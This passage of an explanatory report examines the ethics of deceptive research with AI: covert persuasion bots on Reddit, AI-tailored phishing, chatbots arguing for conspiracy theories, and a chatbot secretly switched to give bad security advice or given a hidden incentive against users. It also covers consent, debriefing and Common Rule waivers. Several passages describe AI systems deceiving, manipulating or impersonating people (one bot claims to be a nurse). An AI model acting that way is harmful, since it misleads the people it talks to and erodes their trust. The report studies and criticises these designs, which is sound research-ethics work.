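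Individual consent could not have covered all the harm in the Reddit experiment. Even if everyone who received an AI reply had secretly agreed to it beforehand, thousands of others could still have read the comments, and users would still have learned that a stranger's life story on the forum might be invented. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the usual rules for research on people focus on individual consent and can miss harm to a community's shared norms. They suggest that future guidelines may need to include consultation with the community, disclosure of AI authorship and a ban on impersonating people in places meant for debate.

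The problem is older than chatbots. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, to see whether its volunteer maintainers would notice, without telling them about the experiment. Even if no single volunteer suffered much, the experiment risked damaging the project, which depends on people trusting the contributions they receive.

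Sen and colleagues recommend getting approval from a platform, its administrators or its moderators when researchers can't ask individuals. They acknowledge that it can be hard to determine who legitimately belongs to a community, let alone who speaks for it. Moderators are well placed to refuse on a forum's behalf, because they enforce its rules and deal with the aftermath, but they are less well placed to agree for someone who would hate to be in the study. A good proposal therefore needs to address individuals who might object, even when the moderators approve.

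### Asking people like the participants

Researchers can seek presumptive consent by describing the study to a comparable group who won't be in it and asking whether they would accept it. The political scientist Scott Desposato recommended this in *What Scholars and Citizens Think of Experimental Ethics* (2015), after what he described as more than 40 years of debate without progress.

When researchers describe a study to a group of people and ask whether they would agree to take part, the description has to include the unpleasant parts. For a phishing test on retired people, those are the false sender, what the researchers record, whether they will reveal the test, and the chance of feeling foolish. The group should resemble the participants and include people who have lost money to fraud. The researchers should also decide what refusal rate is acceptable before they see the answers.

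In *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato (2018) asked the public and scholars about two hypothetical experiments, randomly varying the details. Both groups responded negatively to deception and missing consent, especially when the research had a morally ambiguous aim. In some cases, half of respondents said they would prefer not to be included in a typical field experiment without their consent.

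Suppose that 90 of 100 people say they would accept a study. The share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. If the team tests 1,000 people, it should expect about 100 who would have refused, and perhaps as many as 170. The survey doesn't identify them, so they will receive the emails like everyone else.

The 90 people who accept the deception can't consent for the ten who object. A majority can reasonably decide many things for a group, such as whether a forum should allow bots, but being an experimental subject is more like having a medical procedure than following a forum rule. So the team owes the ten more than a report that most people disagree with them.

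The team should first find out why the ten refused and how strongly they feel. Fisher and Fyrberg, whom the web-debriefing researchers cite, found that about 30% of students might take offence at infringements of consent, but that far fewer were deeply offended. If the ten find the study mildly annoying, a low-risk design may be enough. If several of them lost their savings to a scam and dread a repeat, the team should change the study or find a way to exclude such people, and then ask a new group.

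The team can also let people opt out in advance. A retirement community, for example, could tell members that it occasionally allows research in which some messages are not what they seem, and that anyone can opt out. The evidence on general warnings suggests that such a notice would change behaviour little, since it doesn't announce a particular test. Some of the ten will miss the notice, so the team should choose the content with them in mind and let people withdraw their data after the debriefing. Withdrawal is only a partial remedy, because they will already have been in the experiment.

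High acceptance also weakens the case for skipping consent. If nine in ten people would agree to take part, a team that asks first should lose few of them. It would lose more if it advertised for volunteers, since many people who don't mind a study won't bother to sign up, which is a reason to offer an opt-out instead. Low acceptance means that asking first would lose many participants, but also that skipping consent would impose the study on many people who don't want it.

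Desposato recognised that popularity doesn't make a study right, and compared that reasoning to jumping off a bridge because your friends did. Asking people like the participants for their views works better as a veto. If they object, the researchers probably shouldn't proceed, but if they approve, the study must still meet the other requirements.

### Social challenge studies

Sen and colleagues want researchers to assess this kind of work as medical ethicists assess challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease, for instance to test a vaccine. They define a "social challenge study" as research that deliberately introduces risks such as deception, lost privacy or disrupted group dynamics to people or communities in order to learn something. The definition covers AI persuasion bots and many phishing tests. Their criteria are:

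| Criterion | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Scientific rationale | Address a real social concern with a design that works online |
| Public engagement | Consult affected people and use their feedback |
| Absence of alternatives | Show that no other method gives equivalent knowledge, and record what they considered |
| Appropriate organiser | Have expertise in experiments on people, and a committee to monitor the study |
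| Informed consent | Get it wherever possible, and justify any waiver under strict oversight |
| Deception | Use it only when necessary, with independent review and a debriefing |
| Benefits and harms | Show that benefits outweigh risks, and check for harm during and long after the study |
| Risk minimisation | Run pilots, protect data and use the least exposure that still gives a result |
| Third-party risks | Watch for effects on the wider community and reduce them |
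| Selection of participants | Avoid bias, and avoid targeting vulnerable people without good reason |
| Payment | Match it to the risks without tempting people to ignore them |
| Right to withdraw | Let people leave at any time, or justify why they can't |

The list is useful because it makes researchers consider people outside the study and effects months later, which the four-claim defence leaves out. It also helps to think of deception as having a dose. Sen and colleagues contrast a single mild falsehood with repeated, emotionally charged lies, and would call the repeated lies unethical. A persuasion team could ask how few messages would answer its question, as a doctor asks how little virus will cause an infection.

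The analogy with challenge studies fails on consent. Volunteers in those studies know that doctors will infect them and agree to it, and they can report a fever, get treatment and ask to stop. A Reddit user who doesn't know about an experiment can't report harm, get help from the researchers or ask to stop. Sen and colleagues recognise that unaware people can't protect themselves, and ask researchers to limit the exposure and debrief people when possible.

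But researchers can leave several of the criteria unmet if they explain why. A team can justify waiving consent, skipping the debriefing and giving people no way to leave. In principle, a study could pass with none of the protections that make it acceptable to infect a volunteer. The test for alternatives is also generous to researchers, because an alternative counts only if it is equally realistic, which it rarely is.

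Exposure is also harder to control outside a clinic. Researchers can isolate an infected volunteer, but a persuaded forum user can repeat a false claim to friends whom the researchers will never find.

The comparison with infected medical volunteers fits best when people have agreed to something close to what happens to them, as participants in the eight-week chatbot study had. It fits Gan's study less well. The Reddit users had agreed to nothing, so the comparison counts against the experiment on them.

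## Writing the consent form and the debriefing

The wording of the consent form largely determines how much participants have agreed to, and it can also affect the result. Researchers normally have to explain afterwards whatever they left out, but the explanation can upset participants or fail to correct their beliefs.

### Full disclosure

*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) recommends telling people before a chatbot study that they will talk to a language model, what the risks are and what will happen to their data. It also cites a warning from the sociologist Chris Bail that people who know they are talking to a language model may react to the idea of AI rather than to the conversation.

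Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Both kinds of argument changed beliefs more among people who trusted AI.

Telling participants that they are talking to an AI can distort a result, depending on the situation the study represents. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chemtrails knows that it is an AI, so disclosure reproduces real conditions. When a scammer uses a chatbot to pose as someone's grandson, the victim isn't told that it is an AI, so a study that discloses this no longer measures the scam.

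The consent form warned participants about inaccurate information, but their average belief in the conspiracy theories still rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale after they talked to a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and by 11.9 points after they talked to the standard version. So a general warning doesn't always prevent a large effect. The warning may have weakened the effect, but the experiments can't show by how much because everyone received it.

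### A hidden or false purpose

In the consent form, many researchers describe the procedure but not the reason for it. In *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023), readers of an Irish news website agreed to take part without learning that the topic was misinformation. They read six news stories about COVID-19, two of which the researchers had made up. After the debriefing, the researchers asked them again for permission to use their data.

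A consent form that hides the study's topic stops participants from hunting for fake stories, and they can still refuse to join or leave halfway. However, the results cover only people who volunteered.

A false purpose takes more away from participants. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, told 15 people that they were testing how useful a new cybersecurity chatbot was. The participants used it to set up a work laptop in five tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and nobody reported suspecting a trick.

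The researchers then revealed the real purpose and presented the correct advice before asking people to sign what they called the real consent form. Anyone who refused would still receive the full $45, and the researchers would delete their data. The bad advice couldn't damage anyone's own computer because participants worked on a virtual machine without internet access.

*Honesty in Human Subject Research* objects that nobody can consent to deception retrospectively. Asking for a signature afterwards is still useful because it lets people who object stop contributing to the research. Participants need to receive full pay whether or not they sign, since otherwise the researchers would be paying them to agree.

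Late withdrawal can bias a result if the people who fell for the trick are the ones who leave. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 participants fall for it, and 20 of those 200 then withdraw and have their data deleted. The measured rate drops from 20% to 18.4%, which is tolerable. If 150 participants withdrew instead, the measured rate could be anywhere from 5.9% to 23.5%, depending on who left, so it would be a much less reliable estimate for the original group. Researchers should therefore report how many people withdrew, even though they can't report anything else about them. In the laboratory study *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021), nine of the 389 people who completed both sessions withdrew their consent after debriefing.

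### Authorised deception

*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a study, which it calls authorised deception, in which 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In some groups the chatbot had a hidden incentive, such as making people more dependent on AI. The consent form said that the assistant was an AI and listed "mild persuasive language" as a risk. It also said "we will not describe all study details up front" and promised to explain more at the end.

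This is more honest than saying nothing, but it is a weak form of authorisation. A participant learns that some information is missing, not that the assistant may be working against their interests. A clearer version could read:

> We will mislead you about one part of this study, and we can't tell you which part until the end. The AI assistant may try to influence you in a direction that is bad for you. Afterwards we will explain everything. You can then ask us to delete your data and still keep your full payment.

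Despite the notice the researchers gave, people whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of shifting toward the harmful belief. Stronger wording might have reduced this effect, although the older psychology experiments reviewed by Hertwig and Ortmann suggest that telling people deception *may* happen changes little. Telling them that it *will* happen, as in the version above, is more likely to change their behaviour. A team can use "may" only if some participants, such as a control group, really are not misled.

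A team can test whether the consent form's wording changes the results by running a pilot on a low-stakes topic, randomly giving half the participants the clear wording and half the vague wording. If the effects are similar, the team has no good reason to use the vague form. The pilot must be fairly large, because a difference between two effects is harder to detect than either effect alone.

### Consent now for a test later

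People can also agree to be tested at some point without knowing when. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with peer reviewers in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. Their system, The AI Scientist, writes complete machine learning papers. To find out whether one could pass review at a workshop of a leading conference, they submitted three among the 43 papers that the workshop reviewed.

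The conference leadership and the workshop organisers agreed to the study beforehand, and the University of British Columbia's ethics board approved it. Reviewers were told that a small number of submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any potentially AI-generated papers. One of the three AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The researchers withdrew all three after review, as they had decided in advance, so no AI paper took a place from a human author.

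Reviewers only needed to be unsure whether the paper they were reading was written by AI, but the warning may still have affected the scores. Suspicious reviewers might have looked harder for faults, which would make the AI's success more impressive. But if the reviewers most hostile to AI opted out, the rest would have been more generous. The warning could also have harmed the people who wrote the other 40 papers, since a reviewer might mistake awkward human writing for AI.

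Phishing studies can also get consent in advance, by asking volunteers to agree to receive some emails over the next six months that are not what they seem. People become less watchful as time passes between consent and the test, and a team can measure this by randomly assigning the month of each person's test. If 8% click in the first month and 12% in the fifth, the first figure is probably too low because people were still on guard.

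A long delay also weakens consent, because people may forget that they agreed. An occasional reminder with a way to leave would help, although it would also renew their suspicion. In the AI phishing trials with volunteers, the delay was generally much shorter.

### No consent

In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe ethics and accuracy as conflicting requirements. They call an experiment ethical if it exposes participants to no risk, and accurate if researchers can argue that its success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that of a real attack. The accuracy requirement makes skipping consent attractive.

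Omitting advance consent doesn't remove every source of error, because colleagues talk and one person who spots a test email can warn a whole office. Researchers may also still need consent for a survey that accompanies the test. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a simulation in a Norwegian hospital, analysed clicks from 819 people but survey answers from only 62. The clicks show how the workforce behaved, but the answers explain only the reasons of the small group willing to respond.

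Even when a committee waives consent, researchers need to tell the truth to the people they misled, and the less those people knew beforehand, the more the researchers need to explain in the debriefing.

### What goes into a debriefing

According to *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, a debriefing should correct false beliefs, let people withdraw their data, deal with distress, and justify the deception to the people deceived. A message that says only "this was a study" does none of these things.

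The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells researchers to explain deception as early as is feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection. In field experiments, people who learn the truth early can tell others who are still taking part. Baillon and colleagues limited this problem at the Dutch ministry by debriefing everyone, including those who hadn't clicked, the day after the last phishing email. Researchers can't do this in a study that runs for months unless they split people into separate groups that don't talk to each other.

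It is better for someone participants already know, such as the IT help desk, to debrief them. People who have just learned that the researchers misled them may suspect another trick, especially after a phishing test. An unexpected email that says "the last email was fake, click here to learn more" looks like phishing. The help desk can instead send a message without links and give a phone number that people can look up for themselves.

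In the debriefing for their phishing test, Baillon and colleagues explained the purpose and design of the research, how they had protected employees' privacy, and where to send questions. They also reassured employees that the email was fake and that nothing would happen to those who had entered personal details. This is a good model for other phishing tests. A persuasion study also has to name each false statement and give the correct information, and any study should offer people a way to withdraw their data.

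### Whether debriefing corrects false beliefs

Standard debriefings often fail. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, showed people misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among those who received no debriefing than among people who saw harmless content. It was still 8.4 points higher among those who received a standard debriefing before answering, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Standard debriefings worked better for trivial myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in each hemisphere.

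Clayton and colleagues then tested a more demanding debriefing. Immediately after measuring people's beliefs, they presented a detailed fact-check and made people click a button to affirm that they had seen false information for the purpose of research. Across two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale. The standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Some of the improvement may be people repeating what they had just affirmed, and the researchers call for longer studies of whether people sincerely change their minds.

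The fact-check probably matters more than the timing, since moving the debriefing earlier didn't help the whole sample in another of their experiments. Greenspan and Loftus also found that specific corrections work better. Participants watched a video of a theft, and leading questions then suggested false details, such as that the thief had stolen a camera instead of a wallet. About a week later, some people who had received a typical debriefing still endorsed the false details. In a second study with 439 people, the effect disappeared when the debriefing named and described those details.

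Even a careful debriefing can leave some people with a false belief. Greene and Murphy showed people invented COVID-19 stories, then told them that each one was false and gave them the correct information. A week later, the rate of false memories among 1,547 people had fallen from 12% to 7.25%. People who had seen the stories were no more likely to plan to act on them than people who hadn't. But after a second debriefing, 11.5% still remembered and believed a story that linked a contact-tracing app's developers to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy known for misusing Facebook data.

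Those results may look better than they should, because only 1,738 of the original 4,228 participants completed the follow-up, and people who distrusted the researchers were probably less likely to return. The researchers also debriefed everyone, because they didn't want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. So some of the decline could be ordinary forgetting.

The longer follow-up by Murphy, Loftus and colleagues is encouraging. Six months after a fake news study, they contacted 630 participants who had been debriefed. These people were less likely than new participants to report false memories of the stories they had seen, and less likely to form a false memory of a new fake story.

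Researchers have also tested debriefing in harder cases, where they had persuaded people that a made-up event happened to them. In *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants believed in a planted event before the debriefing and 6.8% afterwards. Three days later, 8% of the 101 who answered still believed in it. Children may be harder to correct. Greenspan and Loftus describe a study in which nearly 40% of elementary school children still strongly endorsed false memories, such as choking on candy or being abducted by a UFO, after debriefing.

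A team that deceives 1,000 adults should expect dozens to leave with a false belief, even after a good debriefing. If holding that belief would be dangerous, for instance because it concerns a medicine, the team should choose a different falsehood.

### Correcting what an AI told people

Specific claims are harder to correct when a chatbot did the persuading, because it tells each participant something different. In the first three conspiracy experiments, the AI made roughly 12 or 13 relevant, checkable claims in each conversation, and no standard leaflet could cover them all.

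Costello and colleagues used AI for the correction too. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy began by reading that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o. The researchers had given it the earlier conversation and the first AI's instructions, and told it to identify and rebut each false claim.

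| | GPT-4o without safeguards | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief after the AI argued for the conspiracy | 13.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 points | 15.4 points |
| Final belief compared with the start | 5.8 points lower | 3.2 points lower |

The correction more than reversed the average effect, and did so again in the experiment with newer models. This is the best evidence so far that researchers can repair this kind of harm. Moving people past their original views is mostly welcome here, because fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. But in a study about abortion or taxes, a debriefing that did this would be a second round of persuasion.

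It is unclear whether the correction lasts, because people last rated their belief in the same session, minutes after learning that the AI had misled them. Some may also have given the answer that seemed expected. An earlier study by Costello and others gives some reason to think the correction would last, since it found that AI conversations against conspiracy theories still had an effect two months later. But those participants had held their beliefs before the study, and nobody had just told them that an AI had lied to them.

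After the correction, the researchers also measured belief only in the theory each person had discussed. The AI's arguments for one conspiracy theory had slightly raised belief in others, and had increased trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants didn't answer those questions again, so it is unclear whether they left with more trust in a technology that had just deceived them.

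A correction that works on average can still fail for some people. By comparing each person's ratings from before the study and after the correction, a team can identify anyone who ends, say, ten points above where they started, and have a human contact them. A human should also check a sample of the corrections for false claims. When standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, 4.5% of its relevant checkable claims were false.

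### When the truth upsets people

Some researchers argue that debriefing can do more harm than the experiment. The best-known case is an April 2005 study at Indiana University, described in *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005). The team collected information about students' friendships from public websites, then sent students emails that appeared to come from a friend and linked to a page asking for a username and password. The university's human subjects committee allowed the study to go ahead without the students' consent. About 72% of students fell for an email that appeared to come from a friend, compared with 16% for one from a stranger.

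After the students found out, *Phishing for Credit*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, reported that the study had drawn "lots of attention on campus" and that the researchers had set up a blog where participants could vent. Angry students called the experiment unethical, and some wanted the researchers punished. The researchers had sent deceptive emails to one group of students under the names of another, so a student could also be angry about an email falsely sent in their name.

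Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz did not debrief people after a later experiment with imitation eBay messages. People who clicked reached the real eBay site, and the researchers learned only that they had logged in, not their passwords. The researchers and the committee judged that debriefing was the only part of the experiment that could hurt anyone. Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson defended this reasoning in a 2007 paper on designing phishing experiments. They argued that asking for consent would spoil a realistic test, and that telling people afterwards they had been fooled could cause embarrassment and anger that they would otherwise avoid.

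The argument has some force. If someone clicked a harmless link, noticed nothing and has no false belief that matters, learning that they fell for a trick leaves them worse off, at least briefly. Debriefing also can't give them back the choice that the researchers took away.

People who get angry at a debriefing are angry about what the researchers did, and the debriefing is how they find out. If distress were a sufficient reason not to tell participants about the deception, researchers would have the strongest reason to hide the studies that people would object to most.

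Skipping the debriefing can also cause distress. Someone who suspects that they gave their password to a criminal may spend hours changing passwords and calling their bank. In a persuasion experiment, skipping it also leaves people with any false beliefs the experiment gave them.

Researchers can make debriefing less painful. Greenspan and Loftus found that people had a more positive experience with a detailed debriefing than with a typical one, but their participants had misremembered a stranger's jacket, which is less embarrassing than giving away a password. After a phishing test, researchers can tell people privately how common the mistake was. A student who learns that 72% of recipients fell for the same email has less reason to feel stupid. Researchers can also send everyone the same explanation, so that it doesn't single out those who clicked.

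Finn later took a more demanding position. In a 2018 paper on the ethics of phishing experiments, he and the bioethicist David Resnik argued that such experiments can be ethical without ordinary consent if researchers minimise risks, protect confidentiality, let people opt out before the study begins, and debrief them afterwards. Requiring debriefing is better than leaving it to the researchers' judgement about who might be upset. Embarrassment alone doesn't justify an exception. The strongest case for one is when contacting someone would endanger them, for example by revealing to an abusive partner that they had used a support forum.

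### A debriefing plan for an anonymous forum

Suppose a team has run five AI accounts on a discussion forum for two months, with the moderators' permission but without telling users. The accounts posted 600 replies to 500 users. Some replies contained factual errors, and one account claimed to be a nurse. The team knows the users only by their usernames.

The team should start with a private message to each of the 500 users:

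> For two months, researchers at [university] ran five AI accounts on this forum. One of them replied to you on [date]. It falsely said that it was a nurse. It also said that [claim], which is wrong. [Correct information and source]. We did not ask for your permission because [reason]. If you reply from this account by [date], we will remove your data. You don't need to give your name or a reason. The moderators have confirmed this message in a post at the top of the forum.

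The rest of the plan follows the evidence above, but many steps only partly work.

| Step | What the team can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the community | Ask the moderators to pin a post that names the five accounts | Know who has read it |
| Tell the people who received replies | Send the 500 messages | Reach people who have deleted or abandoned their accounts |
| Correct false statements | Check all 600 replies and post a correction under each one | Reach people who read a reply and never return to it |
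| Get people to acknowledge the correction | Ask them to confirm that they have read it | Require it, as a survey can |
| Check what people believe | Send a short survey a week later | Learn about people who don't answer, probably the majority |
| Let people withdraw | Delete data when someone asks from the same account | Remove copies of the conversation from other people's archives |
| Help people who are upset | Name a contact outside the research team | Notice distress in someone who doesn't write, or know that a user is 14 |
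| Help silent readers and people they told | Publish the corrections | Identify, contact or survey any of them |

The timing of the debriefing is also a problem, because a user who received a reply in the first week would not learn the truth for nearly two months. Telling that user earlier would probably end the experiment, since one angry post could alert the whole forum. The team could have posted fewer replies over two days and debriefed everyone on the third, much as Baillon and colleagues did with their emails. They could not then have measured the effects of long-term exposure, but people would still have remembered the conversation when they were debriefed. Users of the forum where the Zurich researchers ran their covert experiment learned about it from the moderators.

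Since the team can't correct what silent readers believe, it should have deceived them less. It didn't need to invent the nurse unless it was studying invented identities. It could also have told the AI to use only accurate arguments. When Costello and colleagues did this with standard GPT-4o, the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6. This rule would prevent the team from measuring how well an AI persuades by lying. The team would also still need a debriefing, because the AI in that experiment still raised belief in mostly false theories by selecting true but misleading facts.

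## Getting the study approved

A team usually has to submit its design, consent form and debriefing plan to an ethics committee. In the United States, the committee works from the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), federal agencies published the policy in 1991 and left it almost unchanged until a major revision in 2017.

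An invented proposal illustrates the rule. A US university team with a federal grant wants to know whether phishing emails get more clicks when an AI tailors them. The AI will read the public web pages of 1,000 employees of the team's own university and write each of them a personal email. Another 1,000 employees will get a stock message. The employees will not know about the study in advance. The link in each email will lead to a harmless page, the team will record who clicks, and the IT help desk will explain the study to everyone the day after the last email.

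### Does it count as research on people?

The Common Rule, part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The team's study meets this definition because the team wants to learn about phishing in general. If the university's security office sent the same emails only to find out which departments need training, that would probably not be research.

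A living person is a human subject if researchers obtain information about them by intervening or interacting with them, or use their identifiable private information. Emailing someone is an interaction, so the employees are human subjects.

Without the emails, the answer would be less clear. Private information is what people can reasonably expect nobody to observe or publish, and a staff web page doesn't qualify. A team that only had an AI compile profiles of 2,000 people from public pages might not need a review. But the rule also covers researchers who generate identifiable private information, so the study could still fall under it if the team used a model to guess from someone's posts that she is ill.

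The Common Rule mainly covers research with federal support. However, *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) notes that US universities generally require committee approval whoever funds the study. A university team therefore can't avoid review by giving up its federal grant.

### The exemption for harmless experiments

Some research on people is exempt from most of the rule. The exemption that best fits AI experiments covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, with no significant lasting harm, and the researchers must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. Participants must agree to the intervention beforehand and supply the data through spoken or written responses or recordings. Privacy conditions also apply.

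If researchers deceive participants about a study's nature or purposes, the exemption applies only if participants authorised the deception by agreeing to take part after being told that they would be unaware of them or misled about them.

The US Department of Health and Human Services published an advisory committee's guide to the exemption, with worked examples (HHS, 2017). In one study that qualifies, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal, and the researchers secretly vary whether the restaurant suggests a tip. The researchers tell customers beforehand that they will reveal certain aspects of the study only at the end. In one that doesn't qualify, students agree to use a simulated dating app, knowing that the researchers are withholding something, and a member of the study team poses as a date and rejects them. The committee expected many students to feel ashamed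 and humiliated, even after the debriefing. A simulated romance scam would presumably not qualify for the same reason.

The phishing proposal fails because nobody agrees to take part beforehand. A version with volunteers could meet that condition if the consent form said that some emails would be deceptive, but it could still fail others. People find it embarrassing to fall for a scam, a click may not count as a written response, and the advisory committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. Most phishing studies send their emails over days or weeks.

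Persuasion studies fit better. A single conversation in which a chatbot with a hidden aim argues about tax policy could qualify if the consent form warns people that they may be misled. The eight-week chatbot study by Velez and colleagues would be too long. It would be hard to argue that the experiments that raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than ten points did no lasting harm without assuming that the correction lasts.

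The requirement for authorised deception is also weaker than it first appears. The restaurant customers learned only that some information would come later, which is about as vague as the notice in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Researchers who want people to know what they are agreeing to will have to write a clearer notice than the exemption seems to require.

### What the committee weighs

If a study isn't exempt, the committee's chair or one experienced member can approve it alone, provided it poses minimal risk and falls into a category on a federal list. Otherwise the full committee reviews it. Only the full committee can reject a study. It has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, and it can invite outside experts, who don't vote. A team that plans to deceive people has good reason to ask for full review, because a single professor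 doesn't represent the people who will be deceived very well.

The committee must find that the researchers have minimised the risks. When it weighs the remaining risks against the expected knowledge, the rule requires it to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. The chance that fraudsters will learn from the results is therefore outside the committee's review, and the researchers have to deal with it themselves.

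### Five conditions for skipping consent

The proposal needs a waiver of consent. The committee can grant one only if it finds, and documents, that the study meets all five of these conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk. The harmless link is the easy part. The record of who clicked is more dangerous because a manager could use it against someone, so the team should guarantee that the university's managers never see names. The committee should also read sample emails. A message about a late parcel and one about a cancer test can lead to the same harmless page, but the second could ruin someone's day.
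2. The team could not practicably do the research without the waiver. This is the hardest condition for the proposal to meet. Czybik and colleagues got a useful result even though they had to announce their training, but the team can reply that the warning may have biased it. The rule doesn't define "practicably", so the committee has to decide whether a somewhat biased answer would be good enough.
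3. If the research uses identifiable private information, the team could not practicably do it without having that information in identifiable form. The AI needs names to write the emails, but the analysis doesn't. The team can replace names with random codes and destroy the key once the deadline for withdrawing has passed. It should delete the tailored emails too. An email that congratulates someone on a new paper about Baltic herring identifies its recipient even without a name.
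4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. If the university has promised its staff notice of any monitoring, a secret click log arguably breaks this condition. Someone who thinks that deception wrongs people even when it doesn't hurt them could argue that no covert study meets it. Committees that grant waivers evidently read it more narrowly.
5. Whenever appropriate, people will receive additional information afterwards. The help desk's message provides it. The words "whenever appropriate" leave room for skipping the debriefing, as Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz did after their eBay experiment, so a committee that wants one should make it a condition of approval.

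A sensible committee would probably send the proposal back and ask for a general notice to all staff with a way to opt out. The team would still need a waiver, because staff who don't opt out haven't given informed consent.

Under the rule, a committee can alter consent, letting researchers leave out some of the standard information, but it can't alter certain general requirements, including that people receive the information a reasonable person would want in order to decide. A full waiver lifts that requirement too. Read literally, the rule makes it easier to tell people nothing than to ask for their consent with a form that hides something important. Committees shouldn't treat this as a reason to prefer a full waiver, since a person who gets an incomplete form can at least say no.

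Universities add their own requirements. Brigham Young University's guidance, *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, makes the lead researcher responsible for justifying the deception, showing that alternatives are inadequate and monitoring participants for distress. The application must include a timeline for the debriefing.

The federal rule may change soon. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists wider exemptions for some low-risk research among the revisions the department is considering. The department was still working on its proposal in September 2026, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* by the newsletter writer Gill (2026).

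### The psychologists' rule

Psychologists must also follow the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Standard 8.07 allows deception only if the study's significant prospective value justifies it and "effective nondeceptive alternative procedures are not feasible" (quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong).

Standard 8.07 requires psychologists to justify the deception itself. The Common Rule's conditions for a waiver concern missing consent, so a team could meet them without explaining why it needed a particular lie. Under Standard 8.07, a psychologist who wanted the AI emails to come from an invented colleague with a sick child would have to show that an invented colleague without a sick child wouldn't work.

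The standard also bars psychologists from deceiving people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, whatever its scientific value. For example, a psychologist couldn't clone a grandson's voice and have an AI phone his grandmother, who doesn't know about the study, to say that he has been arrested. This would be forbidden even though the results might help prevent a common fraud.

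The American Psychological Association's ethics code binds psychologists, but computer scientists run many of the phishing studies. The code is under revision. Public comment closed in March 2025, and *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session on the current draft at the association's August 2026 convention.

### Canada, Britain and committees that only advise

Canadian research institutions follow the *Tri-Council Policy Statement* (TCPS 2), issued by the country's three federal research funders. Its conditions for altering consent resemble the American ones. The research must pose no more than minimal risk, the change must be unlikely to harm participants' welfare, and it must be impossible or impracticable to do the study with prior consent. Researchers must also define exactly how they want to alter consent. Where it is possible, practicable and appropriate, they must debrief participants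 and let them refuse consent afterwards and withdraw their data. The American conditions require only that participants receive "additional pertinent information", so a Canadian committee has firmer grounds for insisting that they can withdraw their data.

Britain has no general law on social research comparable to the Common Rule. Universities run their own ethics committees, and funders and professional bodies set the standards. Under the British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics*, deception is inappropriate if participants are likely to feel discomfort or anger, or to object, when they learn the truth. The Indiana University phishing study, whose participants were furious, would have been hard to approve under this standard. The code treats expected anger as a reason not to deceive people, rather than as a reason to skip the debriefing.

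Elsewhere, an ethics committee may only be able to advise researchers, as was the case for the University of Zurich faculty committee that reviewed the Reddit experiment. A study described as "reviewed by the ethics committee" may therefore have gone ahead against some of the committee's recommendations. Readers need to know what the committee recommended and whether the researchers did it.

### Two studies that committees let through

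University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code, disguised as small fixes, to the Linux kernel's maintainers in August 2020. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four submissions in the case study, one of which was valid. The maintainers didn't accept any of the flawed ones.

Reviewers at a leading security conference scored the resulting paper in the top 5% of submissions, according to a later account by the programme chairs (IEEE S&P, 2021). One reviewer briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. After people objected to the paper's summary on Twitter that November, the chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics committee. The committee decided that the work wasn't human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

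A second row in April 2021, over an unrelated project by the same group, led the conference to review the paper again. It concluded that the researchers had given the ethics committee too little detail about the experiment. It criticised the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of putting bugs into critical software, and argued that an experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative, with much less potential for harm. The evidence was also weak, because the maintainers had rejected the three flawed fixes for reasons that weren't necessarily related to the bugs. The researchers withdrew the paper before the conference could vote on retracting it.

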